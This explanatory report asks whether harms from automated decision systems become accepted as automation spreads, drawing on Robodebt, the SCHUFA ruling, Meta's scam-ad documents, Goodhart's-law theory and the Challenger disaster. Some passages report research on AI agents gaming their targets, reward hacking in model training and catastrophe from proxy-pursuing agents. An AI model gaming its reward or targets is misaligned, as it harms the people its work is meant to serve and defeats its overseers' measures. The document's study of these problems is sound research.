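# Do harms from automated decisions become accepted as automation spreads?

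## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Automated decision systems are computer programs that organisations use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whose benefit claim needs checking. An organisation usually builds or buys such a program to improve a measure such as costs saved, debts recovered or clicks won. The program can hurt people in ways the measure doesn't count, and courts, journalists and public inquiries have documented cases in several countries. The broader claim is that, as automation spreads, such harms become an ordinary part of how organisations work and people stop objecting to them.

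In a hypothetical case, a benefits office installs software that compares claimants' files with employers' payroll records and bills claimants when the two differ. Managers judge the software by how much money it recovers each month. Of the 1,000 bills it sends each month, 100 go to people who owe nothing, because an employer logged a payment under the wrong month or confused two workers with the same name. Many of the 100 pay anyway, since contesting a bill takes weeks of letters. Their payments raise the software's score as much as payments from people who do owe money.

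The office is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the decision system and benefits when the system meets its target. An affected person is anyone the system makes a decision about or who bears its side effects, such as the claimant and the sister who lends her the money. Money recovered is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about, which here is that everyone receives the right amount. According to the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026), a mismatch between what people believe they are measuring and what they are measuring can be a major source of harm, and those who choose the measure rarely check for it.

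The wrong bills are collateral harm, which results from how a system pursues its target but is not the system's purpose. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most articles on harm from algorithms never define harm. Those that do usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined it as a setback to someone's interests, measured against how that person would otherwise have fared. By that measure, software that sends a claimant a wrong bill has not made her worse off if a clerk working by hand would have sent her the same one. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, define harm as damage to third parties and sort it into nine types, from financial loss to environmental damage.

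Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. Here, the claimant loses weeks while the office gains the revenue. Factory smoke is the textbook example. In *Algorithmic pollution*, Marjanovic, Cecez-Kecmanovic and Vidgen extend the comparison to software and complain that other scholars often dismiss its harmful effects as unintended or even inevitable.

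What should count as an automated decision is less obvious. European and Californian law differ on whether software still makes the decision under human review, such as when a clerk must press "confirm" before each bill goes out. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a woman had failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its business partners made the decisions. The court treated the score itself as a decision because, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

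California's 2025 rules are narrower than the European approach. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), they exclude a tool if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A tool can therefore be excluded even if a clerk who meets these conditions agrees with it 99 times in 100. Regulators had narrowed an earlier draft of the rules, and Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* connects the narrowing to the governor's concern about stifling industry. The European approach is more useful for a question about harm, because claimants get roughly the same outcomes with that clerk as without her. In this report, an automated decision therefore means a decision about a person that software makes, or recommends so strongly that a human usually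 follows the recommendation.

### Four steps

The claim contains four separate propositions.

1. Optimising a proxy harms what the proxy omits.
2. Operators learn of the harm and leave it in place.
3. Staff, overseers, the public or the affected persons come to accept it.
4. All this grows as automation spreads.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target, gives a general reason to expect the harm, but not to expect that the benefits office will tolerate it. The managers may count the incorrect bills in the first month and repair the payroll match in the second. Or they may count them and do nothing, while an ombudsman, a court and the claimants keep fighting. Australia's Robodebt programme, which used an algorithm to pursue hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for false debts,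 ran from 2016 to 2019 and ended when a court ruled it illegal, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme*. One office may also become completely indifferent while errors across the country fall, because every other office has bought better software.

The proposition about growth is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the volume of harm or to its acceptance. If ten offices install the same program, they send 1,000 wrong bills a month where one office sent 100, so the volume of harm grows even though nobody's attitude has changed. Growth in acceptance would mean that people object less than they used to when they meet the same harm. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* addresses volume and distribution, arguing that algorithms may leave the kinds of harm unchanged but alter how far those harms reach and whom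 they affect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) comes closer to addressing acceptance. It argues that repeated dealings with automated systems may contribute to shared expectations and formal rules, provided that organisations build the effects into their practices. But the new rules it describes include procedures for contesting a machine's recommendations, so the same process could make objection easier.

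### Routine harm and accepted harm

A harm is routine when it recurs, the operator knows of it, and no corrective change follows. It is accepted when some named group no longer treats it as a reason to change the system. Normalisation is the process by which a harm that people once treated as a problem becomes routine and then accepted. McLoughlin (2026) draws the same distinction in *Living Above The Algorithm*, a review of scholarship on AI and normalisation, arguing that repetition can make a practice routine without making it legitimate, and that people can see something as normal without thinking it right. The review includes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance, which describes how an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal.

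The word "named" in the definition matters because different groups can respond differently to the same harm. Clerks at the benefits office may regard wrong bills as part of the job while the auditor has never heard of them and the claimants are furious. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar split in welfare administration, in which officials come to equate fairness with following the routine and citizens respond with caution or avoidance. The paper presents this as a mechanism, not a measured result, but the possibility of such a split makes "society has accepted it" a poor summary of almost any case.

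Acceptance also doesn't settle whether a harm is acceptable. Sending the incorrect bills would still be wrong even if most of the public accepted it. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that studies of acceptance miss morally relevant features of a technology, while ethical analysis usually leaves out the opinions of the people involved. The four steps concern whether people accept a harm.

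Four kinds of case test these definitions. The first is an error that nobody has noticed, such as a payroll match that fails every month without the office knowing. The harm recurs, but it is neither routine nor accepted, because the operator does not know about it. This rewards ignorance to some extent. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that, without legislation and reporting standards, developers and operators have little incentive to acknowledge harms publicly. A manager who turns down a cheap audit because she fears what it would find still counts as knowing, whereas an office with no reason to suspect an error does not.

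A deliberate harm falls outside the claim. If the office bills people it knows to be innocent because it wants their money, the harm is its method rather than a side effect. Deliberate concealment of a collateral harm, however, is some evidence that the overseer had not accepted the harm, whatever the people concealing it thought, because people do not usually deceive an overseer who has stopped caring. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026) found that two of six people referred to it over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of another department during the preparation of a Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

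Some accepted harms are trade-offs that the people affected would themselves endorse. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of software that predicts the best radiation dose for a cancer patient. The hospital knows that the dose damages the patient's body, and continues treatment. This harm is both routine and accepted on the definitions above. Diberardino and colleagues distinguish harms, which set back someone's interests, from wrongs, which treat someone unjustly. The patient suffers only a harm, so there is nothing sinister in the case. It is also not an example of normalisation, which requires an earlier objection to have faded.

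Whether people would endorse a trade-off depends heavily on its terms. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of trade-offs in automated decisions, participants were more willing to accept a privacy risk when the information seemed less sensitive or its use seemed appropriate to the setting. The study concludes that the trade-off should be explicit when the stakes are high. The same test is fair for the benefits office. Claimants might agree to a few wrong bills in return for faster payments and quick refunds, but someone would have to ask them about that trade-off first.

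Resignation is the hardest case because it looks like acceptance from outside. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow use the term for people who want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it. They regard this as a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview on a University of Sydney website, Draper says that people "may accept undesirable practices as inevitable". This is a weaker sense of "accept" than the one defined above. A claimant who pays a wrong bill because she sees no way to fight it, but still thinks the system should change, has not accepted the harm. One test would be to give such claimants a free one-page appeal form. If objections then rise sharply, the earlier silence was resignation.

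The form would miss some people who have accepted a continuing harm. They have adapted their preferences to their circumstances and no longer feel a setback that a reasonable outsider would recognise at once. Diberardino and colleagues raise this possibility as a difficulty for Feinberg's definition.

### Signs of acceptance and signs against it

Acceptance is a state of mind, but an operator's decisions can be evidence of it. An operator that budgets for a harm, or sets a level below which it will not act, has at least decided to tolerate some of it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of articles about internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives examples. According to those documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the likelihood of fraud at 95 per cent or more, and in the first half of 2025 the team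 that vetted suspect advertisers could take no action that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of company revenue. The ban threshold is weak evidence by itself, since any program that separates honest advertisers from fraudsters needs a cut-off. A limit on how much revenue the company will lose to reduce the harm would be much stronger evidence, but Meta's spokesman said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

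Relabelling a harm is another sign that it has become accepted. For example, staff who once logged each wrong bill as a fault begin to log it as expected variation, and the bill no longer triggers a review. A low rating shows a change only if someone once rated the problem higher. At Meta the ratings moved the other way. The company classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem in 2022, but in 2025 it gave its handling of scams the top score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. The change shows alarm about consequences for Meta, but it is little evidence of how the company weighed its users' losses.

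Falling complaints or press coverage can also indicate acceptance, but only if the harm has not fallen too. Suppose that in the benefits office's first year, 100 people get wrong bills each month and 40 of them complain. In the third year, only 10 people complain each month. If the office still sends 100 wrong bills, people have given up or grown used to it. If it now sends 25, the share of victims who complain is still 40 per cent, and their attitudes have not changed. The number of complaints is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an independent count of wrong bills.

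Evidence against acceptance includes repeal of the system, compensation, resignations and fines. Robodebt is a large example. After a 2020 settlement, the plaintiffs appealed because of new evidence from a government inquiry, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. TRT World puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. A government that pays that much has not come to see the harm as normal. But the scheme still ran for about three years, and the later payments are little evidence of what its staff thought during that time.

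Each of these signs can be weak evidence against the claim. An office can repeal a program and then buy a nearly identical one, and a manager may resign to end a discussion that others wanted to continue. A fine shows that the regulator objects, but the operator may have budgeted for it. In its documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion and estimated its revenue from just the legally riskier scam advertisements at $3.5 billion every six months.

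### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence for the first proposition, that optimising a proxy does harm, is data on what happened to people. A program's test scores are a poor substitute, because, as Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with real outcomes. Appeal records are better but easy to misread. If 20 recipients of the office's 1,000 bills appeal and 15 win, the overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that are reversed) is 75 per cent, but the error rate across all 1,000 bills is still 10 per cent. Even good outcome data rarely show who knew about the harm.

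Official inquiries and company documents are the main evidence on whether operators leave a known harm in place, but both are skewed samples. Inquiries tend to follow scandals, so they over-represent harms that somebody eventually refused to accept. A harm that everyone had accepted might never lead to an inquiry. Leaked documents are skewed because someone chose which ones to release. Incident databases are also skewed. The collection of more than 1,500 cases behind the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues draws on media, research and legal reports, so it contains the cases that reporters, researchers and lawyers noticed.

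Theory can explain why an operator would tolerate a harm that others bear, but not how often operators do. Experiments can test whether repetition dulls people's judgement, or whether a target pushes people and AI agents towards harmful choices. But a volunteer who judges invented cases for an hour may not respond as a clerk in her sixth year on the job would. Surveys measure public attitudes directly, though answers about "AI" in general may reveal little about how people feel about incorrect bills. Direct research on normalisation is also very recent. Of the 46 papers in McLoughlin's review, 45 date from 2024 or later.

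Testing whether acceptance grows over time requires long data series that track the harm, the objections to it and the amount of automation separately. Automation and tolerance could rise together because something else, such as tight public budgets, drives both. Historical records of other harms cover longer periods than data on software can, and they include harms that people tolerated for decades and then stopped tolerating. However, whether the harms from automated decisions are similar enough for comparison is open to dispute.

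## Theory: why optimising a proxy harms what the proxy leaves out

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy in 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. The version about proxies and targets is a later rewording. Also in the 1970s, the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's claim bears more directly on harm, because he predicted that the activity being measured would get worse, whereas Goodhart predicted that the number would become less informative.

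### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote both statements in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and distinguish four mechanisms that can produce the effect. The benefits office from the hypothetical case is not one of their examples, but it can illustrate all four.

Suppose the office ranks claimants by the debt its software estimates and bills those at the top. Each estimate combines a true debt with some error from the payroll records, so picking the highest estimates also picks out large errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. If true debts and record errors both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, a claimant whose estimate is $1,000 above average owes, on average, only $500 above it. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it is mild. People with high estimates still owe more on average than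 people with low ones, and the office can correct for the effect by halving each estimate's distance from the average before billing, though some individual bills will still be wrong.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the estimate and the debt changes at extreme values. In the office's old files, mismatches of a few hundred dollars might nearly always come from undeclared wages, while most mismatches above $20,000 come from a clerk merging two people's records. Software that learned from ordinary files and then searches for the biggest mismatches will select cases where a mismatch no longer reliably indicates a debt.

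Causal Goodhart occurs when an operator acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Branches that close cases quickly may also make fewer errors, because good record-keeping helps with both. If headquarters installs software that closes cases faster, speed improves but record-keeping does not, so errors need not fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the programs that score chatbots' answers during training, gives a similar example. If longer answers tend to be better only because they are more informative, selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

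Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The office might hire a collection firm and pay it a share of what it recovers. The firm can raise its income by concentrating on people who rarely contest a bill, whether or not they owe anything. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this group. They also include the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Researchers have also tested whether AI agents game the targets they receive.

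A proxy can also be wrong before anyone optimises it. For example, the US health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy that works well at first can deteriorate when people optimise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance, because the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

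### What happens to the things nobody counts

The four mechanisms explain why a measure and a goal diverge, but not why the loss should fall on whatever the measure omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation based on scarce resources. In its model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world. A machine controls these attributes, but its proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so once the machine has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can, and nobody changes the proxy.

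Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Suppose the benefits office has ten units of effort to divide among recovering money, processing claims quickly and checking that bills are correct. The value of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit adds more value than the fifth. The true value is the sum over all three tasks, but the proxy includes only recovery and speed.

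| Effort on checking | Effort on each counted task | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 0 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The equal split in the top row gives the highest possible true value. Optimising the proxy moves all the effort from checking to the counted tasks, which get five units each. The proxy rises by 22 per cent, from 3.65 to 4.47, while the true value falls by 18 per cent, from 5.48 to 4.47. Most of the loss comes from cutting the last unit of checking, which removes 14 per cent of the original true value. Cutting checking from 3.33 units to 2 removes about 1 per cent. Because the proxy rises with every cut, a manager who watches only the proxy sees an improvement at each step.

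The result also depends on how the office was using its ten units to begin with. If it had been spending them all on checking, its true value would have been 3.16, and optimising the same proxy would have raised that by 41 per cent. Optimising an incomplete proxy can therefore improve an organisation that was badly run.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that optimisation can push the person's total welfare below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, for any level of welfare, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because ever larger gains in one attribute eventually fail to make up for losses in another. Second, at least one uncounted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The benefits office doesn't meet the second condition, because effort on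 checking cannot go below zero, and the loss stops at 18 per cent. An actual claimant may lose much more, because a wrong bill can lead to further debts or the loss of a home, but the proof does not show that real losses are unlimited.

Measuring more attributes can reduce the total loss without helping the people who depend on an attribute that is still left out. If the office's work had ten attributes of this kind and the proxy counted nine of them, the same arithmetic gives a total only about 5 per cent below the best possible, which comes from an equal split. The tenth attribute would still get nothing, so the people who depend on it would be as badly off as before.

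A constraint protects those people more directly. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, observe that designers often use constraints to guarantee a baseline ethical or social standard. If the office has to spend at least two units on checking, optimisation still raises the proxy by about 10 per cent and lowers the true value by only about 1 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the machine cannot change the uncounted attributes at all, and the proxy values the counted ones correctly, then every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But somebody has to know what to protect, and the list of uncounted attributes may be long and partly unknown.

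The operator can also update the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the proxy always counts the attributes where a little more would do the most good, and if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the worked example, a manager who saw that checking had dropped to one unit would add it to the proxy, because an extra unit of checking would now do about twice as much good as an extra unit elsewhere.

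This reply depends on the model's assumption that the person who sets the proxy also cares about everything it omits. That assumption often fails in the cases this report covers. At the benefits office, managers set the proxy but its omissions harm claimants, so the managers may have little reason to update it even when they can see the problem.

Like omission, giving a little credit for an intermediate step can have large effects, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves. In its main example, the proxy rewards an intermediate step one-twentieth as much as the final goal. After reaching the goal, the system has to wait a very long time for its next reward, so it gets the highest average score by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, if opening a debt investigation takes a minute and resolving one takes several weeks, software that gets even slight credit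 for open investigations could score best by never resolving any.

### When optimisation helps, stalls or harms

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine optimises as far as it can, whereas most organisations stop short of that. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model an option's measured value as M = G + ξ, where G is its true value and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M, such as the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how G changes among the remaining options as the selection gets stricter.

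The answer depends heavily on the tails of the distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

If G and ξ both follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, stricter selection keeps raising G. The correlation between M and G among the remaining options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. If G has a fixed maximum and ξ has an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, G rises for a while and then levels off, so further selection is useless but does no damage. Selection becomes harmful when G has a fixed maximum and ξ follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common.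 G rises at first and then falls, because the options with the highest scores are increasingly the ones with the largest errors.

The benefits office may well resemble the harmful case. A claimant's true debt cannot exceed the benefits she received, but a misplaced decimal point can produce a mismatch of almost any size. The office could remove much of the danger by setting aside any estimate larger than the total it had paid her, which would exclude the most extreme errors.

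El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective a decision-maker can be when errors have heavy tails. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Even in the harmful case, however, G falls only to the average that picking options at random would give. This holds whenever the error is independent of the goal, because a higher G then always makes a high M more likely. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors are more extreme for options with lower true value. Stricter selection then lowers the average G without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of G.

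Feedback between a system and its users may create such a link. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and tested candidate algorithms with a measure that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest score on the goal was 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

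A lighter tail in the error does not always mean less danger. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that goal and error are independent, and find a case where the goal falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. They call Goodhart's law "strong" only when the goal falls towards its minimum. By that standard, the power-law case above is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong because M and G become negatively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, which could make the result more robust.

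### Whether to limit optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) uses these results to argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit how strongly they optimise it. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so every proxy omits something, and they cannot know the tails of the discrepancy between the proxy and what they want. The omissions leave many directions in which the discrepancy can grow, which, the paper argues, makes the harmful regime a plausible default. It recommends that developers stop training early or restrict the capacity of their models, because nobody can tell in advance where harm begins.

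It is hard to dispute that every proxy omits something, but this is equally true of proxies in the benign regime. The claim about unknowable tails is much weaker for a narrow decision system than for a general-purpose one. The benefits office can check 500 of its largest bills by hand and count how many of the people billed owed the money, though it would learn less about the stress the bills caused. The claim that harm is the default goes further than the mathematics. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions, and they infer from these that relative tail thickness matters most. The case in which a lighter tail does more damage is a reason to doubt that inference.

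The last premise is true, but an operator that cannot locate the breaking point in advance may still notice on reaching it, by tightening selection gradually, auditing a sample each time and going back when results get worse. This is reasonable when the harm is reversible. Maier and colleagues are concerned with an irreversible loss of control over AI, which would be too late to fix once noticed. A wrong bill that the office refunds within a week is nothing like that, but an eviction is somewhat closer. The proposal also has a practical gap, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a particular limit falls short of it.

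Two other papers support limiting how strongly a proxy is optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI training, reports that high proxy scores commonly go with real quality at first, but stop doing so once strong optimisation produces kinds of output that were rare in the scoring program's own training data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxy would leave people better off than they are now, but it does not show how to find that proxy.

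### Competition between operators

Competition may prevent an operator from stopping early, even if it wants to. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) argues that any competition has to rank its participants on a single scale, which then becomes their target. In his simulation, agents, which could represent laboratories or companies, differ in how far their working practices favour the proxy over a shared goal. In each round, the agents see how they rank and adjust their effort. Some of the low-ranked agents then drop out, and imperfect copies of high-ranked ones replace them.

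Practices can drift towards whatever raises the proxy even if no one sets out to game it. Suppose five collection firms work for the benefits office, and each year it drops the firm that recovers the least. A firm that checks every debt before sending a bill is likely to be dropped first, and its replacement will probably copy the most successful of the others. After several years no firm checks carefully, although no manager decided to stop checking. In Braganza's model, a personal commitment to the shared goal can hold the drift at an intermediate level. He calls it "lock-in" when competitive pressure undermines people's ability to pursue that goal, and observes that such systems can remain stable even when the problems are widely known.

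How much damage the drift does depends on the proxy. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) presents an earlier version of the model, in which an angle represents the relation between proxy and goal. Each unit of work aimed purely at the proxy changes the goal by the cosine of that angle, so it contributes half a unit at 60 degrees, contributes nothing at 90 degrees, and does damage beyond 90 degrees. In the model, competition also makes agents work harder, and effort is highest when competition is moderate. Ranking firms by a good proxy can therefore benefit the public even if every firm cares only about its rank.

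John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, extend the idea to brains and ecosystems under the name "proxy failure". They argue that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, though the failure is often only partial. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024), a commentary published alongside the paper, finds the case for a single underlying phenomenon convincing. Another commentary objects that mental rules of thumb also rely on proxies but do not fail through this kind of feedback, perhaps because everyone involved has the same goal. A third, which bears directly on automated decisions, points out that organisations often adopted objective measures because subjective human judgements were unjust, so abandoning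 a flawed proxy may bring that injustice back.

The theory predicts harm when resources are scarce, the proxy omits something people value and the pressure to optimise is strong enough. It makes no prediction about acceptance, because none of these models includes a change in how people regard the harm. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model still values the attributes the proxy omits, but loses them anyway. Braganza's agents can still value the shared goal while competition pulls their practices away from it. Harm can therefore recur for years even when everyone knows about it and nobody has accepted it.

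## Theory: why organisations tolerate harms that others bear

A factory owner burns more coal if he doesn't have to pay for cleaning the soot off his neighbours' houses. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou analysed such externalities as a gap between what an activity yields to the investor and what it yields to everyone. Ronald Coase wrote in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that most economists had concluded from Pigou's work that the government should make the owner liable for the damage, tax the smoke or keep the factory away from homes.

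Coase disagreed, pointing out that stopping the smoke also harms the factory. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would settle on the cheapest solution overall, whichever side the law favoured. If the smoke did $500 of damage a year and a filter cost $300 a year, the neighbours would rather buy the filter themselves than live with the smoke. But bargaining has costs, as Coase stressed, and people subject to automated decisions are badly placed to bargain. A customer doesn't know that her insurer's software will wrongly refuse her claim next month, so she can't offer to pay for a more careful check. Coase's point about harm to both sides still applies, because preventing every wrongful refusal would make decisions slower and more expensive for everyone else.

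### When wrongful refusals pay

Suppose the insurer's software wrongly refuses some claims worth $1,000 each. Each wrongful refusal saves the insurer $1,000. If the customer appeals and wins, the insurer has to pay the claim after all, plus $200 in interest and costs. Assume for now that every wrongly refused customer who appeals also wins. If *a* is the share who appeal, the insurer's average gain from a wrongful refusal is

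1,000 × (1 − *a*) − 200 × *a* = 1,000 − 1,200*a*.

When 5 per cent appeal, the insurer's average gain is $940, so appeals barely reduce the profit. The gain reaches zero only when *a* is 1,000 ÷ 1,200, or about 83 per cent. If one appeal in five fails, the insurer gains $40 on average even when everybody appeals. The numbers are invented and don't show how often people actually appeal, for example in US health insurance.

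A regulator could add a penalty, *F*, for each proven case. The average gain is then 1,000 − *a*(1,200 + *F*), which is zero when

*F* = 1,000 ÷ *a* − 1,200.

At an appeal rate of 5 per cent, the penalty has to be $18,800. Out of 20 wrongful refusals, one leads to an appeal. The insurer keeps $1,000 from each of the other 19 and loses $200 on the one it has to pay, so it is $18,800 ahead. The penalty in the one proven case has to cancel the profit from the unproven ones. As detection falls, there are more unproven cases for each proven one, so the necessary penalty rises steeply.

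| Share who appeal | Average gain with no penalty | Penalty per proven case that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $988 | $98,800 |
| 5% | $940 | $18,800 |
| 25% | $700 | $2,800 |
| 50% | $400 | $800 |
| 83.3% | $0 | $0 |

Legal scholars call a similar rule the multiplier principle. The law review article *Deterrence and Damages* explains that this principle sets the ideal penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so a violation with a 25 per cent chance of punishment should cost the violator four times the harm. In the insurer's case, the claim, the $200 and the penalty likewise add up to $20,000, which is 20 times the original saving. However, the principle multiplies the victim's harm, which may be larger than the operator's saving. If going without treatment does the customer $5,000 of harm, the insurer should pay $100,000 in each proven case.

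*Deterrence and Damages* argues that such large multiples are almost never necessary, because other remedies can deter equally well. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year and a cheap audit would prevent half of them. Auditing would cost it $470,000 in lost gains. If every proven case carries a penalty, the audit cuts the number of penalties from 50 to 25, so each must be $18,800 to make the audit worthwhile. If the regulator penalises only insurers that skip the audit, auditing avoids all 50 penalties, so $9,400 each is enough. But this works only if the regulator can tell a real audit from a sham one.

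Even a large enough penalty may fall on the wrong people. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that extra damages are normally justified only when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. They add that when a corporation pays, the cost often falls on shareholders and customers rather than on the employees responsible. When a public benefits office pays, the cost falls on taxpayers. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings may care little about a penalty imposed after she has left.

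Nobody at the insurer needs to do this arithmetic. Managers who judge the software only by its savings will mistake wrongful refusals for better performance, even if staff still think the refusals are wrong. The calculation can therefore explain why a harm becomes routine, but not why anyone would accept it.

### How NASA came to expect damaged seals

A company that does weigh these sums and goes ahead fits what scholars call the "amoral calculator" model. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this model with Diane Vaughan's theory, in which competent people sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe. Vaughan developed the theory by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings in its booster rockets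 had failed in cold weather.

The process began years earlier with a sign of danger, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded O-rings on shuttle flights. They recorded the damage openly, assessed the problem and tried to fix it. One fix, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely.

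NASA then came to accept some erosion as expected. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, attributes this partly to the order in which evidence arrived. A flight with little or no damage often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Some incidents seemed unlikely to recur because the circumstances were so unusual. Eventually erosion became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

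Each decision to fly also set a new baseline. Engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, so the standard could loosen gradually without anyone deciding to loosen it. The same could happen at the benefits office, where one bill in ten is wrong. Suppose reviewers investigate only if the share of wrong bills rises more than two percentage points above the previous year's. The share could double to 20 per cent in five years without an investigation. If reviewers instead compared each year's share with the original 10 per cent, they could catch the increase in the second year.

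Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, so Vaughan's explanation does not depend on a cover-up. Senior managers relied on the project teams' own analysis of the risk. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for funding and could not run independent tests, and an external panel inspected only occasionally. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the structure of the organisation hid how serious the problem was. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but because of deadlines it would not stop for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in the cold, but by then, as Barkett and colleagues put it, the burden of proof had shifted to the people urging caution.

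### How far the Challenger account carries over

NASA's staff were risking their own mission and their colleagues' lives, and the disaster led to a presidential commission. An operator whose automated decisions harm outsiders may never suffer such a disaster itself, because a claimant who pays a wrong bill adds to its revenue.

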